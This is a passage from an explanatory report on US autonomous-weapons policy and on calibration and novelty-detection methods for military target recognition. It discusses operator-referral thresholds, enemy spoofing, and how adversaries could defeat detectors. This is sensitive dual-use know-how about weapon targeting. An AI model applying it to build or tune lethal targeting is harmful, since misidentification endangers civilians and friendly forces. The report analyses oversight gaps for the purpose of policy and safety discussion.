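Neither version sets a confidence level below which a weapon must hold fire or refer the decision to an operator. The 2023 text makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so any figures would have to come from other documents. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The definition explicitly rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets, so a weapon that always abstains would not comply.

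The same glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so a weapon has failed if enemy deception makes it hold fire when its designers did not intend it to. But the directive measures success mainly by whether unintended engagements are avoided, and only the phrase about mission objectives discourages excessive caution.

The text also only partly specifies what a weapon should do while it waits for the operator. A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must not continue until the operator answers, but the text doesn't specify how long it should wait, or whether it should circle, return or destroy itself. The text contains no instruction for a doubtful target inside the limits.

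The Department of Defense comes closest to requiring an anomaly detector in a check before fielding. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in surroundings, data inputs or use that might contribute to failures. A detector that flags anomalies during a mission would help meet this requirement, but a team that studies the weapon's logs after each mission might also meet it.

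The reviewers must also verify that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, which partly addresses Moore's complaint about six-month retraining. But a modified weapon may need a new senior review if it faces countermeasures that differ substantially from those in its original approval. An enemy who keeps changing tactics could therefore cause delays in review as well as in reprogramming. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress.

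Many perception systems fall outside the directive because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A surveillance drone can filter out unfamiliar objects badly without breaching the directive, even if its pictures later lead to a strike.

Even a good detector would miss some doubts about identification. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm launched against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A general class such as "tanks" is not a specific target group under the directive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual vehicles thought to have belonged to the formation. Each tank may look familiar to the detector, which would then raise no flag even though it is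 uncertain whether that tank is one the operator chose.

### The dispute over the rules

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, had said much the same without criticizing it. When the directive was released, he told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that it set requirements without prohibiting any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

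The two sides agree that little changed but disagree on whether requirements are enough without prohibitions. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level varies with the circumstances. That is a fair reason not to apply one rule to both a missile battery and a hunting drone, but a weaker reason to set no figure or default for either.

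President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to complete it and required yearly reviews after that. The revision has to fit a policy that calls for faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, robust and controllable systems. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. For a vehicle recogniser moved from desert to snow, this suggests continuing to perform well rather than detecting the change and stopping. Flagging unfamiliar inputs and referring them to a human fits better under controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system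 and take corrective action.

The deadline fell in early September. News coverage up to the start of December does not appear to include a published revision, although one may exist. The 2023 wording is the latest known to be public.

In a letter a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the Pentagon six questions, including how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). He argued that an enemy might want such an incident because the host country could then restrict American bases or overflights. None of the six questions concerns the risk that an enemy could make the weapons hold fire.

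Gallego had received no answer when he spoke to the news outlet NOTUS the following week. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't contain that phrase, and it defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and engage targets without further intervention. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still favoured a law making humans central to decisions on force.

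The Senate Armed Services Committee had by then approved a draft of such a law in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. It would require human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Those records could provide some of the evidence on past cases that deferral rules need. But none of these provisions sets a confidence threshold or requires a weapon to flag an unfamiliar input. The bill was still unfinished on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include robust guardrails in it in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

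## Confidence estimates when sensors and surroundings change

The thresholds in the worked examples, such as 98.5% for the drone's strike, are valid only if the software's probabilities are right. Fog, darkness or a new camera can make those probabilities wrong even when every object in view belongs to a class the system has learned. Most of the research on this problem is civilian and uses street scenes, satellite images or everyday photographs, so its figures are only a rough guide to how a weapon would behave.

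### How scores become a confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs a raw score, which can be any number, for each class. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into percentages. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If a vehicle gets raw scores of 5 for "lorry", 2 for "armoured car" and 1 for "bus", the powers are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. "Lorry" therefore gets 94%, and this highest percentage is called the softmax confidence.

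Softmax only compares the classes' raw scores with one another, so subtracting 10 from every score would leave the percentages unchanged. It does not measure how closely the picture resembles the training images. If fog hides an armoured car's gun but not its boxy outline, "lorry" may receive as high a percentage as it would for a real lorry on a clear day.

Training tends to make neural networks overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) found that a 110-layer network was far more overconfident than an older five-layer one, although it made fewer mistakes. Training penalizes a network less as its confidence in the right class grows. Once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident. The extra confidence carries over to new images, where the network makes more mistakes.

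### Calibration error and referral thresholds

A system is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of miscalibration. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and, for each bin, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

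Suppose an object detector reports 1,000 vehicles in fog, each with 90% confidence, and 700 of the reports are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 points. If the same flight also produced 1,000 detections at 60% confidence, and 550 were right, the gap for that group would be 5 points. The ECE for the whole flight would then be 12.5 points, the average of the two gaps.

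Suppose a designer tested this system in clear weather, where 900 of every 1,000 detections with 90% confidence were right, and set it to refer anything below 90% to the operator. In fog, 300 of every 1,000 detections with 90% confidence are wrong instead of 100, but the system still refers none of them. The operator gets no warning because the scores look the same as in clear weather.

Such a gap does more harm when the stakes are higher. In the strike example, the drone attacks when the probability of a real target is above 98.5%. If fog causes a 20-point gap at the top of the scale, vehicles that score 99% are real targets only 79% of the time. The expected loss from striking one is then 21, compared with about 1.4 for asking the operator.

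Scores can also be too low. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in new surroundings, notes that whether scores are too high or too low can depend on the class, the size of the object and the region. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated an object detector on a large collection of driving images, and its probabilities were almost perfect on new images from that collection. On foggy images from another collection, 17% of the boxes to which it gave a probability of around 9% were real objects. A surveillance system with this fault would discard too many real vehicles or send its operator too many easy cases.

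A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that a system can tell objects apart or that it detects them all. If 70% of the vehicles on a road are lorries, a system that answers "lorry, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero but can't tell a lorry from a tank. For object detectors, the standard version compares confidence with the share of reported boxes that are correct, as Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Query2Uncertainty*, so a vehicle that never gets a box doesn't affect it. According to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared images, calibration is also harder to define for object detectors than for classifiers because it depends on how well a box must fit to count as correct.

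### Noisy data and an uncertain model

Uncertainty can come from the data or from the model. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data that more training can't remove, as with the vehicle four pixels wide. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training images don't determine what the network should do. If no training image shows snow, several networks that fit the images equally well may disagree about a snow-covered lorry. More pictures of snow would reduce the disagreement.

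Fog causes both kinds of uncertainty, because it removes detail and makes the image unlike the training set. Flying closer restores some of the detail, but a snow-covered lorry will still be unlike the training images if none of them showed vehicles in snow. A single softmax score doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present.

### Four ways to improve the estimate

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the lorry's raw scores become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and its confidence falls from 94% to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the system gives the same answer. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 points. But the temperature is right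 only for conditions like those in the labelled images.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The system averages their answers and can treat disagreement among them as a sign of model uncertainty. Rabanser gets a similar signal from snapshots of one network saved during training. This avoids training several networks, but each snapshot still has to process the image.

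Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. If engineers leave it on after training, the network produces a slightly different output each time it processes the same image, and the spread of these outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty.

Evidential methods train a network to output an amount of evidence for each class. In a common version, the system adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities. The uncertainty, which measures how much evidence is missing, is the number of classes divided by the same total. If the evidence for three classes is 17, 1 and 0, the first class gets 18/21, or 86%, and the uncertainty is 3/21, or 14%. With no evidence, each class gets a third and the uncertainty is 100%. In principle, this distinguishes evenly balanced evidence from a lack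 of evidence in a single pass through the network. However, the network learns how much evidence to report from its training images, and it is not guaranteed to report little in fog.

| Method | Computing for each image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | one pass | one network |
| Temperature scaling | one pass and a division | one network |
| Ensemble of five | five passes | five networks |
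| Monte Carlo dropout, five runs | five passes | one network |
| Dropout before the last layer only, five runs | one pass, plus four more of the last layer | one network |
| Evidential | one pass | one network |

The extra passes matter on a small airborne computer because they slow detection. Taylor and colleagues' object detector took 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per frame on a laptop's graphics chip with 4 GB of memory, or about six frames a second. Running five passes in sequence would cut that to just over one frame a second, and tracking vehicles from a moving drone is already hard at five frames a second. A designer could run the ensemble only on the image regions that the detector has cut out, but that would leave the detector's own confidence unchecked.

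### The 2019 benchmark

The standard early comparison of these methods is Ovadia, Nado and colleagues' (2019) *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection, then tested them on distorted copies. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each, making 80 altered versions of each test set. The table gives the median ECE across these versions, in points, and the level that the worst quarter exceeded.

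| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, lost much of its advantage under heavy distortion, while ensembles held up best. Widening a single network brought no such benefit under medium or heavy distortion, so the ensembles' lead didn't come simply from having more units. Five networks gave most of the gain. Dropout's results come from 128 runs per image, which makes them less practical than they look, although the benefit of extra runs shrank after about five. Applying dropout only before the last layer took less computing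 but did worse than full dropout.

On a third dataset, of clicks on online advertisements, temperature scaling did harm. The median ECE was 11.3 points with it and 9.7 without.

### Newer tests on aerial, street and radar data

Recent results are less favourable to ensembles. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it, using four collections of satellite or aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images.

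Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest, but confidence didn't fall with it. For the eight encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 3 points on clean images to 40 under medium cloud. Temperature scaling left it at 40. Ensembles helped somewhat under medium cloud, but for one encoder they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. These ensembles were weaker than those in the 2019 tests because their members were five small classifiers on the same fixed encoder, so they all used the same image features. One alternative classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images.

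The team also tried abstaining on the least confident 10% of images. On clean images this raised accuracy on the rest, but the gain shrank to zero as conditions worsened. Across the corrupted tests, about one image in ten had shifted unusually far in the encoder's feature space and still got a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence. A confidence threshold for referral to a person would miss these images. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images made more than twice as many of these errors as those trained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because their features changed less when the image got worse, which would have kept confidence high. One encoder doesn't fit this explanation, because its features barely changed yet it made the fewest of these errors.

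Choosing a system by its calibration in good conditions wouldn't have helped much either, because the encoders' ranking by expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images bore almost no relation to their ranking under medium cloud.

Results on street scenes are more encouraging. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested two detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. One used cameras and the other used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Under ten kinds of artificial corruption, the camera system's calibration error rose from 8.6 to 13.0 points and the lidar system's from 15.5 to 22.5. A correction fitted in normal conditions, separately for each class, still reduced the errors under corruption to about 7 points for both systems. The correction used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the share of detections near that score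 that were right, but never maps a higher score to a lower share. A single correction for all classes was much less effective.

The team's own method models the internal features of correctly detected training objects and adjusts the confidence of a detection according to how far its features lie from them. Under corruption, this lowered the per-class figures by only a few tenths of a point. The gain was larger when the team calibrated the camera system in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error was 3.6 points instead of 5.1. The simpler of two versions added about 0.6 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, so the method may suit a small computer better than an ensemble does.

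Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did slightly worse than no correction, even in normal conditions. Each run produces its own set of boxes, and matching and merging these sets lumped together small objects that stood close to each other. A column of parked vehicles seen from the air might cause the same problem. The ensemble also found objects less accurately than a single network.

The closest evidence to military use comes from Rainey and colleagues, who trained networks on simulated radar images of ten classes of vehicle, with heavy random noise. They measured accuracy and flagged unfamiliar inputs by how far an image's internal features were from those of the nearest training example. They set this check to flag 1% of images like those in training. The study tested flagging rather than calibration, but the classes were familiar and only the conditions changed.

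| Test images | Flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle (two classes, 114 images) | 82–96% | 26–81% |

For the four networks that the team examined in detail, flags were most misleading on the noise-free simulated images. The check flagged many or most of these images, although the networks classified nearly all of them correctly. The real images from similar angles drew fewer flags, but the networks made more mistakes on them. The number of flags is therefore poor evidence of whether a system still works. A flag did carry some information about a single image, since each network was right less often on flagged real images from similar angles (52–78%, depending on the network) than on unflagged ones (76–92%).

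### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. Instead of one class it outputs a list of classes, which contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The basic procedure is:

1. Take 99 labelled images that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each, subtract the classifier's confidence in the correct class from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
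3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new image, list every class for which 1 minus the confidence is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.75, the list contains every class with a confidence of at least 25%. A vehicle that scores 55% for "lorry", 30% for "armoured car" and 15% for "bus" gets a list containing lorry and armoured car. The system could refer a case to a person whenever the classes on its list require different actions. Poor confidence scores make the lists longer, but the guarantee still holds.

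The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's result is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. That 90% is an average over all images, so the lists might contain the right class for 95% of lorries and only 60% of tanks.

A related method called conformal risk control can limit the share of objects that a detector misses. As Taylor and colleagues apply it, the system measures the average share of objects missed, R, at different confidence thresholds on n labelled images. It then picks the highest threshold for which nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) is no more than the permitted share. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, R can be at most about 19.2%. The margin between the two figures allows for the one image not yet seen.

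Weather breaks exchangeability because it persists from one frame to the next. A drone that takes off into fog will record fog in every frame, whatever the share of foggy images in its calibration set. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects, but it missed 28–36% at night. Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds stayed within the limit with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, while a single threshold for all four conditions missed 25% of objects in fog.

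This approach requires the system to identify the conditions it is operating in, and the team's attempts to recognise fog from the camera image alone failed. It also can't recover objects that the detector never finds. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at the lowest threshold, so no choice of threshold could guarantee a miss rate below that.

Calibration relies on new images resembling the calibration images, and an enemy violates this assumption more thoroughly than the weather does. If the enemy picks a paint scheme because it fools the software, the new images are selected for causing errors, so the error rate on the calibration images is a poor guide to how often the system will be wrong.

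Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. If the weights exactly matched how much more or less common each kind of image had become, they would restore the guarantee for changes such as more fog. Engineers have to guess the weights, so the guarantee is only approximate, and weighting can't help if the calibration set contains no fog at all. Taylor and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with sudden changes, where weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%.

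Adaptive versions adjust their working error target after each prediction. If the aim is for 10% of the lists to lack the right class, the system lowers its working target by 0.9 points after each failure, which makes the next lists longer, and raises it by 0.1 points after each success. These changes cancel out when one list in ten fails. Over a long run the failure rate approaches 10% for any sequence of images, even one chosen by an enemy, but failures can still cluster just after conditions change. The system also needs to learn the right answer soon after each prediction. A system watching a harbour might get it from ships' identification transponders, but a drone over a front line often has no such source.

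## Recognising objects the system was never trained on

Calibration and conformal prediction assume that the correct class is on the system's list. The list had no class for the whaling ship, so no correction to the scores could have produced the right label.

Most tests of image recognition are closed-set, meaning that every object belongs to a class in the training data. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) defined a more realistic task, open-set recognition, in which objects of unknown classes also appear and the system has to reject them while still classifying the known ones. Out-of-distribution detection is a wider term, but it means much the same thing when the difference from the training data is a new class.

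Rejecting low-confidence cases isn't enough for this task because, as Boult et al. (2019) put it in *Learning and the Unknown*, "uncertain is not unknown". They also consider a catch-all "background" class insufficient, since it can only contain things that somebody thought to include.

### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, which caught the whaler and which researchers call the maximum softmax probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits usually scored higher.

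Softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores, and the energy score keeps it. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the raw scores for the classes, the energy is

E = −log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

A low energy suggests a familiar input. The vehicle with raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 has an energy of about −5.1. Subtracting 10 from each score leaves "lorry" at 94% but raises the energy to about 4.9, which might be enough to flag the input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of a familiar photograph and a novel one. Their softmax confidences were 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

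Training can give some classes higher raw scores than others regardless of the image, so the energy score may make a novel object look familiar if it resembles one of those classes. To correct for this, *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average raw score on familiar images before calculating the energy.

A third kind of score measures distance in feature space, where each image is a point whose coordinates are the network's internal features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies. If z is the image's list of features, μ the average for a class and Σ the covariance matrix (which records how features vary together within classes), the squared distance is

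D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The detector calculates this for every class and keeps the smallest result. If the features vary independently, a difference of 3 in a feature with a variance of 9 adds 1 to the total, while the same difference in a feature with a variance of 1 adds 9.

This formula works best if each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption and found that it failed for the network used. Their method scales all feature lists to the same length, then scores an image by its distance to the kth nearest training image. Rainey and colleagues used this method in their radar tests. To set a threshold that flags 1% of familiar images, a designer can sort the nearest-neighbour distances of 10,000 reference images from smallest to largest and take the 9,900th. The computer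 has to store the features of every reference image. For 50,000 images with 512 features each, that takes about 100 MB at standard precision, which matters on a small drone.

The fourth approach changes the training. In outlier exposure, the network also trains on a large collection of images that belong to none of its classes, and learns to give them evenly spread percentages. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimized the sum of two averages:

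- for familiar images, −log p(correct class)
- for outliers, λ times the average of −log p(class) over all the classes

The second part is smallest when each of ten classes gets 10%. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image tests. The outliers used in training need not match the inputs the system later receives. A house-number classifier trained with everyday photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. But a network trained with noise-distorted images as outliers memorized the noise pattern and detected new objects no better than before.

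*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, in the ideal case, training an energy score with outliers amounts to training a classifier to separate the familiar images from those outliers. Such training therefore offers no guarantee about a vehicle that resembles neither. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) adds that the method doesn't solve cases where the anomalies are very subtle or the normal images very diverse. Both conditions are likely on a battlefield.

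### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually compare these scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input is scored as more anomalous than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

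The other common figure is FPR95, the share of novel inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but a false positive here is a novel object that passes as familiar. An FPR95 of 30% therefore means a detection rate of 70% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that false-alarm rate, the detector would flag about 60 familiar objects an hour in the hypothetical fleet that classifies 1,200.

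Some papers use the opposite convention. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of novel inputs and report the share of familiar inputs that are also flagged. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure cut that share from 34.9% to 9.5%. Readers can't compare these figures directly with those below.

Sun and colleagues applied the scores that need no outliers to the same kind of network, also trained on CIFAR-10. They took the novel inputs from five other civilian collections, and the table gives averages.

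| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.9% | 58% | 42% |
| Energy | 93.1% | 38% | 62% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.5% | 38% | 62% |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.6% | 29% | 71% |

Energy and Mahalanobis distance have the same FPR95, although their AUROCs differ by more than six points. AUROC covers every threshold, including those that would flag half of all ordinary traffic, so a buyer should ask for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the operators can handle. The averages also hide wide variation. The Mahalanobis score accepted 6% of the novel images from one collection and 84% from another.

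### Near and far novelty

A cow among tanks is far novelty, and a new variant of a known tank is near novelty. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for these detectors, near images show new classes in a style similar to the training images, while far images show new classes in an obviously different style. By that definition a cow is closer to a tank than it seems, because a drone films both with the same camera, in the same light and against the same field. Detectors may therefore do worse on the cow than benchmark results for far novelty suggest.

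Novel objects are much harder to detect when they resemble the training classes. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score, used with a network trained to group images of the same class tightly, had an average FPR95 of 11% on the five collections, but 39% when the novel images came from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 includes a "pickup truck" class, for example, which is similar to the car and truck classes in CIFAR-10.

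Whether the detector should flag a new variant depends on the list of classes. If the class is "tank", a T-72 with a new cage over its turret still belongs to it, so a flag is a false alarm. If the list separates models because their armour affects the choice of weapon, the detector should flag the change. Someone has to decide which changes should be flagged before the detector's error rate can be measured.

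### Radar images of vehicles

The standard military test set is MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s with radar images of ten types of vehicle, including T-72 tanks and a bulldozer. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along an aircraft's path into a picture.

*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2022), a US Air Force Research Laboratory paper, used MSTAR to test both near and far novelty. Each run drew seven vehicle types at random as the known classes and treated the other three as novel. The training outliers were about 100,000 other radar images, 90% of them showing ships and none showing an MSTAR vehicle. The table gives the average AUROC over 250 runs in which the classifier had 25 labelled images of each known type.

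| Novel inputs | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The three held-out vehicle types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated radar images, three backgrounds | 52.5–68.3% | 87.2–97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

An AUROC of 21% is far worse than guessing, and means that after ordinary training the classifier was usually more confident about noise than about the vehicles it knew. Outlier exposure corrected this almost completely but raised the AUROC for held-out vehicles by only about two points. Training on more pictures of the known vehicles helped more. With outlier exposure and only five images of each known type, the AUROC for held-out vehicles was 67%. An army with few pictures of enemy vehicles will therefore also be worse at noticing when a vehicle isn't one of the types it knows.

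The same paper found a conflict between detecting new vehicles and tolerating new viewpoints. The classifier was trained on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal. Known vehicles seen from 30 degrees got scores much like those of novel vehicles. A threshold strict enough to catch the novel types would have flagged most of the known ones at the steeper angle. Civilian methods have the same difficulty. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which covers nearly 40 of them, found that detecting new classes while accepting known ones in changed conditions was a significant challenge for every current approach.

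The earlier *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues, 2021) used harder outliers. Its method, adversarial outlier exposure, alters outlier images to mislead the network, then trains the network not to favour any class for those images. On SAMPLE, another set of radar images, this nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline in key settings.

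Results also depend on which vehicles are unknown. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five MSTAR types and tested it on 3,502 images of all ten. When the known types were a self-propelled howitzer and four armoured troop or scout vehicles, maximum softmax probability separated them fairly well from the other five. When the two groups swapped roles, the best threshold hardly changed but no longer separated them well. Lee and Kim also found that threshold using the labels of all the test images, which no army would have in advance.

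### Infrared vehicles and ships from space

In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) used a US Army collection of 11 classes, most of them Soviet-designed military equipment, plus a pickup and an SUV. They shrank each vehicle's image to 32 by 32 pixels. Their system multiplies the classifier's percentages by scores from a second network, also trained only on known classes, and flags the input as unknown if the highest product is too low.

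The AUROC was 90% with seven known classes and four novel ones, compared with 80% for the best of three other methods. It was 87% when wheeled equipment was known and tracked vehicles were novel, and 79% when the roles were reversed. A larger network classified known vehicles slightly better in the first test but lowered the AUROC from 90% to 82%. Choosing a classifier by its accuracy alone could therefore make the system worse at rejecting unknown vehicles.

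In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) tested classifiers that separate ships from clutter in optical satellite images. They want an operator to know whether to believe a classification. Two open-set models identified unknown images better than OpenMax, an older method by Bendale (2016) that estimates the probability of an unknown class from activity near the end of the network.

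All these datasets are small and orderly compared with what a system would encounter in a war. MSTAR has 10 vehicle types and the infrared set has 11. The experimenters also cropped the images around each vehicle beforehand, so the results don't account for vehicles that an object detector would miss. Lee and Kim note that near-perfect classification on MSTAR hasn't carried over to real use, because real datasets aren't large, good or complete enough. None of the radar or infrared tests described here included a vehicle that an enemy had altered to get past the detector, and even small deliberate changes to an image can defeat these scores.

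### A captured tank

Suppose a classifier was trained on pictures of enemy T-72s, and friendly troops capture one and drive it. The system correctly recognises a T-72 but wrongly labels it hostile. If the tank looks exactly as before, a detector that flags 5% of enemy-driven T-72s will also flag 5% of captured ones. Its AUROC for telling the two apart is 50%, whichever of the four scores it uses.

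New markings help only if they are large enough to show in the image, and the enemy can copy them. Evidence from outside the image would be better, such as a reply to a friend-or-foe query or a report of where the captured tank is. The same problem arises in reverse when the enemy drives a captured friendly vehicle.

### What the impossibility results rule out

The captured tank is an extreme case of overlap, in which the same image could come from either a familiar or a novel source. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that overlap can make it impossible to learn a good detector from familiar images alone. They call detection "learnable" if some training method approaches the best achievable error as the number of training images grows, for every combination of familiar and novel inputs under consideration.

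When novel and familiar inputs overlap, the best policy depends on how common the novel ones are. Treating every T-72 as familiar gives an error rate of 10% if one in ten is captured, but 90% if nine in ten are, in which case flagging them all would be better. Training pictures of enemy tanks contain no information about the share that is captured.

Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can fail even if no image could be both familiar and novel. This applies to detectors of limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks, when the range of possible images is infinite. Any training set leaves gaps, and a picture that falls in one might show a known tank from an angle missing from the training set, or it might show a new tank. The training data fit both possibilities, so the same detector will be wrong in one of them. More pictures narrow the gaps, but no number is enough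 for every possible combination of familiar and novel images.

The problem remains when success is measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for this measure.

These theorems rule out a method that is guaranteed to work everywhere, but they don't show that a particular detector will fail on particular vehicles. The 2022 paper finds that learning is possible when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection is also learnable if every novel input lies more than some fixed distance from all the familiar ones. The number of training images needed may be impossible to know in advance, unless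 the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size.

A cow may well satisfy the distance condition, at least in a good network's feature space, but a new variant of the T-72 may not, and a captured T-72 certainly doesn't. An enemy can also choose equipment that violates the condition, which benchmark makers have no reason to do.

### Large vision and language models

*FodFoM* (2024) uses large general-purpose models to create fake outlier images for training, including outliers that nobody has photographed. It then trims unusually strong internal activations and applies an energy score. For a military classifier, such models could generate pictures of plausible variants that closely resemble the known vehicles, where ordinary outliers help least. But the detector would still be learning to separate known vehicles from generated variants, and the enemy's next variant might look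 different.

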